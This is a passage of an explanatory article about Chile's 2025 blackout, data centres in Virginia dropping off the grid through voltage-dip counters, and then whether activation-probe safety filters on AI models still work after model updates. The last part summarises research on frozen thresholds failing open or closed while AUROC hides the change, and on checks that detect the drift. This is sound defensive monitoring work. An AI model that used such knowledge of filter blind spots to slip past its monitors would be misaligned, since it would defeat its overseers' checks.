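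The simulation does not show which failure mattered most, because the second run corrected all of them together. It also calculates averaged voltages and currents, which may not capture how inverters respond within a single cycle of the current. The authors say more detailed simulations are under way. All four work for the Coordinator, which benefits from a finding that companies could have prevented the blackout by following its rules. The university report supports this conclusion and is harder to dismiss as self-interested, because it also blames the Coordinator and the regulator.

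The report's sharpest criticism is that an automatic scheme to split the grid in two during an emergency was still not in service on the day of the blackout. A 2020 defense plan had called for the scheme, and the Coordinator confirmed the need for it in 2024. The report calls the delay of more than five years unjustifiable. A deliberate split might have shortened the 1.6 seconds of surges, which Velar says activated some of the emergency schemes.

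### Who was responsible?

Chile's consumer agency sued Interchile and the grid company Transelec in March 2025, citing the Coordinator's study. In August the electricity regulator, the SEC, brought charges against eight companies and the Coordinator's board. El Mostrador reports that the SEC accused the board of taking no effective precautions despite knowing about high voltages, overloads and flows near or above design limits.

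The first fines followed in February 2026. Interchile received the largest, 12.5 billion pesos, for causing the blackout and for working on its equipment without proper coordination. Each board member had to pay about 21 million pesos personally. Morel reports in *SEC multa a dos empresas de energía* that the SEC later confirmed fines on Engie, which owns Pampa Camarones, and Generadora Metropolitana, which owns Nueva Renca.

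Interchile's general manager had pointed to the slow recovery, saying that the line was ready for use again 44 minutes after the trip, La Batalla reports. Power took much longer to return, partly because Transelec lost its remote monitoring and control for about three hours, though this loss did not cause the blackout. An audit of Transelec by the consultancy Quanta Technology found that required tests would have revealed possible weaknesses in the power supply of Transelec's control building, according to La Tercera's *Apagón 25F*.

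The board members challenged their fines and won in November 2026. According to 24 Horas' *Apagón del 25F* (2026), the SEC had argued that they let the line carry 1,800 megawatts when the reference value was 1,600. The Santiago appeals court called the charges "unacceptably vague and diffuse" because they did not specify what each member had done wrong or how it contributed to the blackout. One judge dissented because she thought the risks were known beforehand and required more precautions.

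The ruling settles the personal fines but not whether exceeding the reference value contributed to the protection falling short. According to Velar, the 1,800-megawatt flow was 90% of the line's capacity, so a flow could exceed the reference value without overloading the line. Keeping the flow to 1,600 megawatts would have reduced the south's initial shortage by 200 megawatts, about as much as the net shortfall in load shedding. None of the published simulation results isolates the effect of those 200 megawatts.

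### The corrections

The Coordinator ordered an audit of Interchile's protection, control and communication systems three days after the blackout. It released the final report on 19 November 2025, according to Global Transmission. The Coordinator also reminded every company that any work on connected equipment requires a permit. A permit would have let it prepare for the repair on 25 February. Velar also lists an instruction to redesign the communication scheme to meet the independence and redundancy requirements. More independent channels should make one failed module less likely to affect both circuits, but they would not stop a badly synchronized relay from tripping.

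Power companies were ordered to correct the settings that had caused early trips, and small distributed plants had to check theirs. The Coordinator asked for the missing load-shedding data and for changes to feeders with distributed generation, and began reviewing how it sets the amount of load to shed. It has also proposed rules that would let it monitor and control small plants. A feeder's contribution to load shedding changes with sunlight and its customers' demand, so feeders that work well in the evening may contribute far less at midday.

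## Why do data centres drop off the grid for distant faults?

In Chile, load shedding removed less demand than planners had counted on, whereas Northern Virginia has lost large amounts of demand when the grid had plenty of power. On three occasions since 2024, data centers using a total of about 1,500 megawatts or more disconnected at once because their own protection responded to a fault on a single transmission line.

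A short circuit lowers the voltage well beyond the line it occurs on. Suppose the wires have an impedance of 10 ohms between a power plant and a data centre, and 5 ohms between the data centre and the fault. The voltage is close to zero at the fault, so at the data centre it is about 5/15, or a third, of normal. The dip ends when relays disconnect the faulted line, usually in less than a tenth of a second.

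Such a voltage dip makes lights flicker and can crash computers. Data-center companies told investigators that their designs follow the ITIC curve, an industry guideline on how much abnormal voltage computer equipment should tolerate (Bauer, 2025, *Data Center Event*, NERC presentation). Under the curve, equipment need only survive a complete loss of voltage for 20 milliseconds, but relays and breakers often take twice as long to clear a fault.

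### Batteries, flywheels and a counter

Data centres use uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs) to keep their computers running when the grid voltage dips. NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025, describes the main types. Some centres use large battery units that each support 2 to 5 megawatts of equipment, while others put a small unit of 3 to 4 kilowatts in each rack. The batteries last long enough to cover a short dip or to supply power until a backup generator starts. Once the grid voltage recovers, the UPS transfers the computers back to the grid.

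A rotary UPS runs on the energy in a spinning flywheel and starts a diesel engine before the flywheel slows too much. It does not return to the grid quickly, and staff typically have to transfer the load back by hand.

Some data centers also count dips. If a set number occur within a set time, typically three within a minute, the center moves its load to backup power until someone manually reconnects it. NERC does not give the owners' reasons, but the precaution makes sense for a single building. Several dips in a row suggest a grid problem, and repeated transfers use up battery charge that the computers would need in a real outage. Manual reconnection lets staff check that the supply is stable first.

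### Six dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester (a device that diverts lightning surges to the ground) failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent short circuit. Relays cleared it in 42 milliseconds.

Most faults on overhead lines are temporary, so utilities program breakers to reconnect, or reclose, a tripped line automatically. If the fault is still there, each attempt causes another short circuit and another dip. This line's breakers made three attempts at each end. Both ends reclosed together the first time and separately after that, so customers nearby saw six dips, including the one from the original fault. For each dip, the last column of the table gives the number of dips in the 60 seconds up to and including it.

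| Seconds after first dip | Cause | Duration (ms) | Dips within a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Arrester fails | 42 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Both ends reclose | 66 | 2 |
| 15.9 | End A recloses | 58 | 3 |
| 21.3 | End B recloses | 50 | 4 |
| 76.2 | End A recloses | 66 | 2 |
| 81.7 | End B recloses | 59 | 2 |

Voltage in the area fell to 25% to 40% of normal during the dips. About 1,500 megawatts of load left the grid, all of it at data centers. Bauer counts roughly 60 load points at 25 to 30 substations, with losses of 2 to 85 megawatts each.

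Most of the sustained loss, about 1,260 megawatts, came at the third dip, when counters reached their limit of three dips in a minute. That load stayed off the grid for hours because staff had to reconnect it manually. NERC attributes most of the loss to the way the line's reclosing sequence interacted with the counters.

If the second and third rounds of reclosing had each come 45 seconds later, the outcome would have been different, because no 60-second period would have contained three dips. But longer delays would sometimes keep a line with a temporary fault out of service longer, and a counter with a longer window could still reach three. NERC advises utilities to consider voltage-sensitive customers when they configure reclosing, but does not recommend an interval.

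### Too much power and too little current

In 2024 the sudden surplus of power raised the grid's frequency to 60.047 hertz, and the frequency took about four minutes to settle. The rise was small because the generators of the whole eastern grid shared the surplus.

Voltage is a more local problem. The lines absorbed less reactive power once they carried less current, as also happened in Spain in 2025. But capacitor banks, which utilities connect to support the voltage under heavy load, kept producing reactive power. The voltage rose to 107% of normal, and operators disconnected capacitors to bring it down.

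NERC concluded that neither rise was dangerous on this occasion, but warned that the risk would grow with the number of data centers, because planners have traditionally prepared for large losses of generation, not load. Reconnecting 1,500 megawatts of load at once would also cause trouble by turning the surplus into a sudden shortage, so NERC wants utilities to agree with large customers on how fast they may reconnect.

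### The larger loss of July 2026

A similar event on 17 February 2025 also removed about 1,500 megawatts. On the morning of 22 July 2026, the same part of Virginia lost more than twice as much. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, and from Dominion, the local utility.

At 07:56:09 a conductor pulled out of its metal sleeve on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the connection overheat. Each time the fault recurred, relays cleared it within two to three cycles (33 to 50 milliseconds). PJM found no relay misoperations and no stuck breakers.

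Dominion's timeline shows 2,970 megawatts of load leaving the grid at 07:56:33 and another 1,099 megawatts at 07:57:40. Its total load fell by 3,869 megawatts, or 22%, which is less than the two losses combined, perhaps because some load had returned in between. PJM puts the loss at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest load transfer it has experienced. Grid frequency rose to 60.092 hertz. Capacitor banks tripped on high voltage, and operators connected shunt reactors. PJM brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes, and the customers returned their load within half an hour.

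PJM says only that the cause was "likely" the way data centers respond to abnormal voltage. Dominion's log puts the later reclosing attempts 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the first trip, almost exactly as in 2024, and the first wave of load loss appears three seconds after the attempt at 21 seconds. Dip counters would explain this timing, but the preliminary findings do not mention them. Abnormal-voltage alarms had also come in at 07:56:15, before a third dip, so some load may already have disconnected by then.

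The second wave seems to have had a different trigger. *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, an article on the grid operator's news site, PJM Inside Lines, attributes it to the high voltage that followed the first wave. If so, each loss of load made the next more likely, much as each loss of generation did in Spain. But the second wave also came ten seconds after the final reclosing attempt, so the last dips may have contributed.

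NERC had been working on the problem for almost two years by then. It set up a task force in August 2024, then published the incident review, a white paper and an alert to utilities in September 2025. In May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level. On 16 July, six days before the event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year, as POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* reports.

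None of this had yet changed enough equipment. According to the American Public Power Association, FERC had pointed out in June that PJM's tariff did not require large loads to ride through a disturbance, meaning to stay connected until it passes. If its log is representative, Dominion was also still using the reclosing pattern that had set off the counters in 2024.

### Why planners did not see the risk

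The transfers succeeded for the data centers, because the computers kept running. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who works on data-center power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues that no individual setting was wrong. Companies had chosen cautious settings when the industry was too small to affect the grid, then copied the same designs from campus to campus. As a result, many buildings now respond to the same dip in the same way.

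The utility's records also looked good, because its relays had cleared every fault correctly and the event added nothing to the misoperation statistics. The planners had wrongly assumed that the grid would lose only the faulted line. Operators test whether the grid can withstand the loss of any single line, but that test gives the wrong answer if the same fault also removes thousands of megawatts of load.

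To correct the test, planners needed the settings of equipment inside private buildings whose owners were not subject to NERC's standards. Even after the 2024 event, NERC's investigators could see that the load had not come back but did not know why. They learned about the counters on a call with the Data Center Coalition, a trade group.

The mechanism was public knowledge from January 2025, but planners still did not know which sites had it. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand* reports that NERC later evaluated 33,282 megawatts of operating data-centre load and found that grid models could not predict how 25,504 megawatts of it, or 77%, would behave in a disturbance.

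Engineers disagree about what is wrong with the settings. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said after the 2026 event that data centers are "too sensitive" and disconnect too early. Savalia thinks the problem in 2024 was a lack of coordination between the counters and the utility's reclosing. The 2024 record supports Savalia's explanation, since most of the load that stayed off the grid had got through two dips of similar depth before the third. If high voltage caused the second wave in 2026, Bernabeu's explanation fits that wave better.

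### Rules for staying connected

PJM filed its own ride-through rules with FERC on 16 November 2026. They cover computational loads of 50 megawatts or more and would take effect on 16 January 2027, with at least a year for existing sites to comply, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). The technical details appear in PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), from September. It sets these minimum times for staying connected:

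| Voltage, as a share of nominal | Minimum time |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | Continuous |
| 80% to just under 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to just under 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

The longest dip in 2024 lasted 0.066 seconds, about a quarter of the time in the last row. A data center could still draw less power from the grid during such a deep dip, for example by using its batteries. But it would have to return to at least 90% of its previous draw within two seconds of the voltage recovering.

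The draft also bans schemes that move a site to backup power based solely on the number of dips. If equipment limits make such a scheme necessary, the site must stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds. That is just enough for the July 2024 sequence, so one more reclosing attempt on a line could still push a site past its limit.

Texas's utility commission approved ride-through requirements for the state's grid operator, ERCOT, in July 2026, and they took effect on 1 August. Egan and Choi (2026), in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*, list important exemptions, including one for sites that were operating or had approval to connect by 14 November 2025. The requirement to ride through dips to between 50% and 80% of normal voltage does not apply fully until 2028. Egan and Choi also report that Dominion requires some large customers to ride through at least six reclosing attempts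 of 50 to 70 milliseconds each.

NERC's first standards for computational loads passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). They would apply to sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

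These standards deal mainly with the missing information. One covers connection requirements, studies, commissioning and the data planners need for their models. The standards do not set minimum voltages or times for staying connected, but PJM expects NERC to add those requirements in 2027. Until then, a planner may know that a site will disconnect at the third dip, but no NERC rule forbids it.

### What data-center operators object to

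The Data Center Coalition told SAN that NERC's guidance should reflect the technical limits of data-center equipment and should not single out one industry. The first point has some merit for existing buildings. Savalia says that riding through a dip means letting the disturbance reach further into the building than current designs allow. Some sites only need new settings, but others need a redesign that takes years or changes to firmware that its makers never meant customers to adjust. Some installed equipment cannot ride through a dip at all. PJM noted in its September draft that it was exploring deadline extensions for existing sites.

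The complaint about unequal treatment is weaker. Bernabeu notes that many solar and wind plants also used to disconnect during minor disturbances, and PJM and its members adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019. Savalia says mandatory standards eventually followed.

Some of the industry supports such rules. Engadget's *NVIDIA and Google's new coalition* reports that NVIDIA, Google and the startup Emerald AI have formed an alliance that supports clear requirements for staying connected during brief disturbances. In return, they want faster grid connections for flexible data centers. Savalia, who writes in a personal capacity, wants companies to retire the counters that keep a campus off the grid for hours. He also asks utilities to publish their reclosing sequences, because engineers need them to coordinate a data center's settings.

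## Does an AI filter still work after its model is updated?

Virginia's data centers kept counting voltage dips the same way while the grid around them changed. Similarly, an AI filter can stay the same when a company replaces the model underneath it.

The risk that an update will break a filter depends on what the filter reads. Some filters are separate models that read only text, so an update can affect them only by changing what the main model writes. A probe reads the main model's internal activations, which an update changes directly, even for identical prompts.

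Probes are popular because the only extra computation they need is running a very small classifier on activations the model computes anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the probes Google uses in its Gemini models. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a production system in which a probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic.

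### From activations to a score

A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. A simple probe averages these lists over the prompt at one layer, multiplies each averaged number by a weight, and sums the results plus a constant. Engineers find the weights by training the probe on prompts that people have labeled harmful or harmless. They usually rescale the activations first, and the rescaling becomes part of the probe.

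Suppose a layer had only three activations. If a prompt's activations are 0.5, −1 and 2, the weights are 2, 1 and 0.5, and the constant is −0.2, then the score is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0.2, or 0.8.

Engineers set the threshold by deciding what share of harmless prompts they are willing to flag. If they choose 1%, they can score 1,000 harmless prompts and put the threshold at the tenth-highest score. They then freeze the weights, the rescaling and the threshold.

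Suppose an update raises the third activation by 1 for every prompt. Every score rises by 0.5, and some harmless prompts that used to score just below the threshold now score above it. The probe still receives the right number of activations and returns a valid score, so no error appears.

### Why AUROC can miss the damage

The usual way to check a probe after an update is to recalculate its AUROC, which tests how well the probe ranks prompts but does not test its threshold.

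For example, suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful prompts score 3, and the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation, or spread, of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts. The table shows what happens if an update moves every score by the same amount.

| Change in every score | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | AUROC |
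|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 1.0% | 0.983 |
| Down by 0.5 | 57% | 0.2% | 0.983 |
| Up by 0.5 | 88% | 3.4% | 0.983 |

A downward shift makes the filter fail open. It misses 43% of harmful prompts instead of 25%, and it flags fewer harmless requests, so the people making them have even less reason to complain. An upward shift makes the filter fail closed, and false alarms more than triple.

Varshney (2026) showed the same effect on artificial data in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*. Shifting all the scores left AUROC unchanged but cut accuracy at a fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%, not much better than guessing.

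### When fine-tuning spoils the ranking

Some updates lower AUROC. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, froze the probes, and tested them after 12 kinds of model update. The four sets of probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Using six layers and five versions of each probe gave 2,520 test cases.

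Before the full run, Duan fixed two criteria for calling a probe stale: AUROC had to fall by at least 0.05 or end up below 0.70. The results depended mainly on the kind of update:

- **Quantization** stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it is cheaper to run. Only 1.9% of the 840 cases had a fall of 0.05 or more, and none ended up below 0.70.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model further on new examples. With LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small add-on to the model, 43% of cases had a fall of 0.05 or more, and 14% ended up below 0.70. Fine-tuning a model that had already been quantized was worse, with a large fall in 54% of cases.

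The probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large falls in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for the refusal probes. This may be partly because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which could have changed the activations those probes read.

The fine-tuned models usually still contained the information the probes needed. New probes that Duan trained on these models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Another method, called realignment, repairs the old probe's performance without labeled data. It runs the same unlabeled prompts through both models, learns how to convert the new activations back into the old ones, and gives the converted activations to the old probe. In all 111 cases that needed repair, realignment recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70.

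*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports a similar pattern. On a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the AUROC of ordinary probes fell by roughly 0.08 to 0.10 after fine-tuning and by much less after quantization alone.

AUROC can also understate a loss. For Duan's harmfulness probes, AUROC fell by a median of only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. A strict threshold depends on the few highest-scoring harmless prompts, which have little effect on AUROC. However, the share caught is measured with the false-positive rate fixed at 1%, so it does not show how many harmless prompts the old threshold would flag.

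### Eighteen tests of a frozen threshold

Shire and Kim (2026) tested whether filters still work after a model update in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. For each pair of public models, they trained probes on the older one and set a threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then ran the same prompts through the newer model without changing the probes or the threshold.

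The researchers tested 16 updates in two groups. The first group had seven updates, six of which turned a base model, which continues text, into an instruct model, which follows instructions. They also tested two of these on a second dataset, making nine test cases in all. The second group had nine updates, mostly to models that could already follow instructions. A threshold set on 1,000 prompts depends heavily on which ten score highest, so the researchers repeated the calculation with 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.

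They counted a threshold as failing closed if the false-positive rate at least doubled and failing open if it fell to half or less. By this rule, 10 of the 18 cases failed closed, one failed open and seven did neither. The table shows seven of the 18 cases.

| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
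| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% to 68.1% | 0.920 to 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first instruction training | 5.9 | 71.0% to 89.8% | 0.973 to 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% to 57.0% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% to 42.7% | 0.909 to 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last training step | 1.1 | 83.1% to 83.5% | 0.986 to 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

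The largest rise was in the first row, where the threshold flagged 1.01% of harmless prompts before the update and 15.12% after it. (The ratio in the table is higher than 15 because it averages the ratios from many splits.) This case also had the largest change in AUROC of all 18, a fall of just 0.0058. None of the 18 cases met Duan's criteria for a stale probe.

Detection improved in all ten cases that failed closed, because harmful prompts scored higher too, but false alarms also increased. The XSTest test set includes 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. At one layer, the filter flagged 5% of these safe prompts before the Mistral update and 48% after it.

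A filter that suddenly blocks 15% of harmless requests will attract complaints. The failure in the last row of the table is more worrying because it could look like an improvement. In the first section's example of 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, a filter that behaved as it did in the test would flag about 74 harmful prompts and 99 harmless ones before the update, and about 37 harmful prompts and five harmless ones afterwards. Complaints would almost disappear, and a reviewer would find that 87% of the flagged prompts were harmful, up from 43%. Meanwhile, the filter would miss more than 60 harmful prompts, up from 26. The number of flags would drop by three-quarters, but this could also happen if fewer people were sending harmful prompts.

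### How far do these counts generalize?

The 18 cases show that a frozen threshold can fail badly while AUROC stays the same, but they don't reliably show how often this happens. Eight of the ten cases that failed closed are in the first group, which Shire and Kim did not choose by a rule fixed in advance. They also gave the instruct models in that group raw prompts, without the markup that normally separates a user's message from the rest of a chat. The unusual format may therefore have caused some of the damage.

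The format matters in the second group too. In three of its cases, the text around the prompt changed along with the model, and two of these failed closed. When Shire and Kim read the activations at the last position of the prompt instead of averaging over the user's message, those two no longer failed closed: one failed open and the other stayed within bounds. The third case, which had been within bounds, failed open. (The layer and the training settings of the probe also changed in this comparison.)

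Four of the ten cases that failed closed were borderline, because their false-positive rates less than doubled in some of the random splits. With a looser target of 5% false positives, only five cases failed closed, and the same one failed open. A single case doesn't show how common failing open is, especially since its update also changed how the model handles long texts. All the models had 9 billion parameters or fewer.

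Filters held up best after small updates. The four later training steps for the OLMo-2 and Tulu-3 models changed the false-positive rate by less than a quarter. Shire and Kim also cite an anonymous study that found less change after updates to instruction-trained models than after updates to base models.

The effect of an update also depends on the training data, and fine-tuning a model for safety may disrupt its filter more than fine-tuning it on general instructions. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on general instructions and separately on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for making models safer. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times with the safety data. The safety training seems to have moved harmless prompts slightly toward the side that the probe treats as harmful. Shire and Kim trained the model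 only once on each dataset and amount of data, but the safety data disrupted the probe more at all three amounts.

### Two numbers that explain most of the change

Shire and Kim explain the changes with a two-moment model, which uses only the average and the spread of harmless prompts' scores. It takes each old score, measures its distance from the old average, stretches that distance by the change in spread, and adds it to the new average:

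modeled score = new average + (old score − old average) × (new spread / old spread)

Suppose an update raises the average score of harmless prompts from 0 to 0.3 and the spread from 1 to 1.3. A harmless prompt that scored 2.0 would now score 0.3 + 2.0 × 1.3, or 2.9, and the filter would flag it at a threshold of 2.33. If the scores are normally distributed, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 5.9%. The higher average alone would raise it to only 2.1%, so most of the increase comes from the wider spread.

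Before scoring the second group, Shire and Kim recorded a prediction that the model would account for most of the changes there. The model matched the actual change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases, which covered several layers for each update. This figure overstates the model's accuracy because the rate hardly moved in most of those cases. In the 22 cases where it did move, the model was within a factor of 1.5 in 17, compared with only nine for a version that ignored the change in spread.

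The model can explain a change after an update but cannot predict it, because it requires the average and spread of the updated AI model's scores.

### Estimating the new false-positive rate

The company can use the same two numbers for a test that needs no new labels. After an update, it runs the harmless prompts it used to set the threshold through the new model and calculates the average and spread of their scores. It then estimates the share of scores above the threshold, assuming a normal distribution with that average and spread, and compares this rate with the old model's, estimated the same way. Shire and Kim call this the estimated-rate check. It raises an alarm if the estimated rate has at least doubled or at least halved. In the example above, the rate rises about sixfold, so the check would raise an alarm.

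Shire and Kim tested it on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first group and compared it with other ways to detect a damaged threshold.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated-rate check | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

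The AUROC criteria missed almost all the damage. The general Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found nearly all of it but also raised an alarm in almost half of the undamaged cases, because most updates change the scores somewhat. Counting how many stored prompts now reach the threshold worked about as well as the estimated-rate check and is simpler. However, only about ten of the 1,000 prompts start above the threshold, so a few prompts can change the result. The estimated-rate check uses all 1,000 scores but assumes they follow a normal distribution even at the extreme end.

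Neither method examines harmful prompts. Suppose an update lowers the average score of harmful prompts from 3 to 2.5 and leaves harmless ones alone. Detection would drop from 75% to 57%, but the scores of the stored harmless prompts would not change. AUROC would fall from 0.983 to 0.961, a drop of 0.022, which is less than half the 0.05 that Duan counts as large. To catch this, a company has to keep some labeled harmful prompts, run them through the new model and count how many still reach the threshold. It already needs such prompts to train a probe, so setting some aside should not be difficult.

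### Setting a new threshold

If the false-positive rate has changed, the simplest repair is to keep the same probe and reset the threshold using the same harmless prompts. The company runs them through the new model and uses the tenth-highest of the 1,000 new scores as the threshold. In all nine cases of the first group, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

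The repair works only if the stored prompts resemble those the company used to set the original threshold. The company also has to keep the prompts, because the new model cannot compute new scores from the old ones. Shire and Kim cite other work in which harmless prompts from a different source left the rate off target.

A new threshold also does not guarantee the old level of detection. After the Mistral update with the largest rise, the frozen threshold caught 79% of harmful prompts, but only because it flagged so many prompts of every kind. With a new threshold, it caught 35%, down from 40% before the update. On the second dataset, detection fell from 71% to 63%. In the other cases, it stayed close to the old level or rose above it.

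Varshney's artificial data show why the results differ. A new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy when all scores had shifted by the same large amount, but only 17% to 37% when the difference between harmful and harmless prompts had weakened. In the earlier example in which only the harmful prompts' scores fall, the new threshold would again be 2.33, and detection would stay at 57%. When the difference between harmful and harmless prompts weakens, the filter needs a new probe or a repair to the activations.

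Duan's realignment is one such repair, but Shire and Kim found that it does not reliably fix the threshold. They tried two ways of converting the new activations into the old ones. The false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with the first method and in 13 of the 27 with the second. A company that realigns its probe therefore still has to measure the false-positive rate and may have to set a new threshold.

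### Does one degree of drift break a filter?

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, reached a much more alarming conclusion, but they simulated updates instead of testing real ones. They trained classifiers to recognize toxic comments from two models' activations, scaling each comment's activation vector to a length of 1. They then added random noise to the activations and retested the classifiers without retraining them. At a noise level of 0.02, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

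The classifiers' average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and in 72% of the errors the classifier was more than 80% confident in the wrong answer. Confidence stayed high because it depends on how far a score is from the dividing line, whichever side it is on. A score of +2 means 88% confidence that a comment is toxic, so if noise pushes that score to −2, the classifier becomes 88% confident that the comment is harmless. A company that watches only average confidence could easily miss this failure.

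Sahoo and colleagues' formula implies that noise of 0.02 rotates a comment's activations by about 31 degrees. They describe it as about 1 degree of drift, which would mean that even a tiny update could destroy a filter. The formula adds separate random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.02, to each of the 896 numbers in the activations. By Pythagoras's theorem, the total length of the noise is about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, while the activations have a length of 1. Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the activations, so the angle between the original and noisy activations has a tangent of about 0.6, which makes it about 31 degrees.

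Adding 0.02 of noise to each of 896 numbers with a combined length of 1 is a drastic change, because the numbers have a typical size of only 0.033. The noise has a combined length of about 0.6, the square root of the 0.36 that the paper's own appendix gets by multiplying 896 by 0.02 squared. One degree would be roughly correct if that combined length were 0.02.

Sahoo and colleagues report that AUROC fell to about 0.5 for every type of drift at its maximum strength. This result is hard to explain for another of the simulations, which moved all comments by the same amount in one fixed direction. That should shift every score about equally and leave AUROC almost unchanged, as in the table of shifted scores above.

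### What real updates do to the activations

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) provides a check on the 1-degree claim. In a preliminary run where reinforcement learning barely changed the models, the activations for each prompt moved by about 1 degree or less on average, and the AUROC of the old probes changed by at most 0.002.

Real updates can also move activations by as much as the simulated noise did. Tsatsos compared four base models with their distilled successors, which DeepSeek had trained on answers from its R1 model. The activations for a prompt moved by an average of roughly 16 to 38 degrees, depending on the model. Yet when Tsatsos applied the old probes to the distilled models and to instruct versions of the four base models, AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

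This is probably because the simulation added different noise to every comment, while a real update tends to move similar prompts in similar ways. In the example with averages of 0 and 3, adding 3 to every score leaves AUROC at 0.983, while adding independent random noise with a spread of 3 to each score lowers it to about 0.75. Movement that does not change a probe's weighted sum also has no effect on its score. Tsatsos found that each update rotated the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but the size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC.

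The simulation is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary updates do. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently, and they list the size of the drift in production systems as unknown.

They also claim that instruction training makes harmful content about 20% harder to separate from harmless content. However, they compared a 0.6-billion-parameter base model with a 4-billion-parameter instruct model, so the difference could have other causes. Tsatsos compared models that share the same base and found the opposite. In all eight comparisons, a new probe trained on the updated model did slightly better than the original probe did on the base model. Shire and Kim also found a small improvement.

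In Tsatsos's tests, too, the probes' decisions changed while AUROC stayed stable. At the same default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sound harmful but are not when used with the base models, and 38% to 68% when used with the distilled ones. These results, from a different set of updates, support Shire and Kim's finding.

### Where the studies agree

Sahoo and colleagues, Duan, and Shire and Kim all conclude that a company has to test whether its filter still works after an update, because a filter can fail without any warning. They differ on how much work an update requires. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier after every update. Duan recommends testing after any fine-tuning and trying realignment before retraining. Shire and Kim recommend measuring the false-positive rate after every update and setting a new threshold if the rate has moved.

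Evidence from real updates suggests measuring a filter's performance before repairing it, since seven of Shire and Kim's 18 thresholds needed no repair. Running 1,000 stored prompts through a new model also takes little compute, so there is little reason to skip it.

Duan's results differ from Shire and Kim's on how often updates damage the ranking itself. Large falls in AUROC were common in Duan's fine-tuning tests but absent from all 18 of Shire and Kim's main cases. Part of the difference may come from the choice of layer. Duan counted six fixed layers for every model, while Shire and Kim used the layer that had worked best before the update. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw falls of up to 0.11. The models, data and amounts of training also differed, and Shire and Kim say they cannot explain the gap.

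The disagreement matters less for a company that tests both the ranking and the threshold. It should be most careful with quantization, which looks safe in Duan's results because the ranking survives. But Duan did not report how many harmless prompts a frozen threshold flags afterwards. Varshney points out that some quantization methods add a constant offset to activations, the kind of change that does not show up in AUROC. Shire and Kim cite another anonymous study in which a probe with a fixed threshold flagged fewer prompts after engineers compressed the model by pruning (removing some of its weights). Companies often compress a model just to save money, so they may not think of compression as an update that requires retesting the filter.

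## How do AI filters behave on unfamiliar inputs?

A filter can also get worse when people start sending it a different kind of text, even if neither the filter nor the model has changed.

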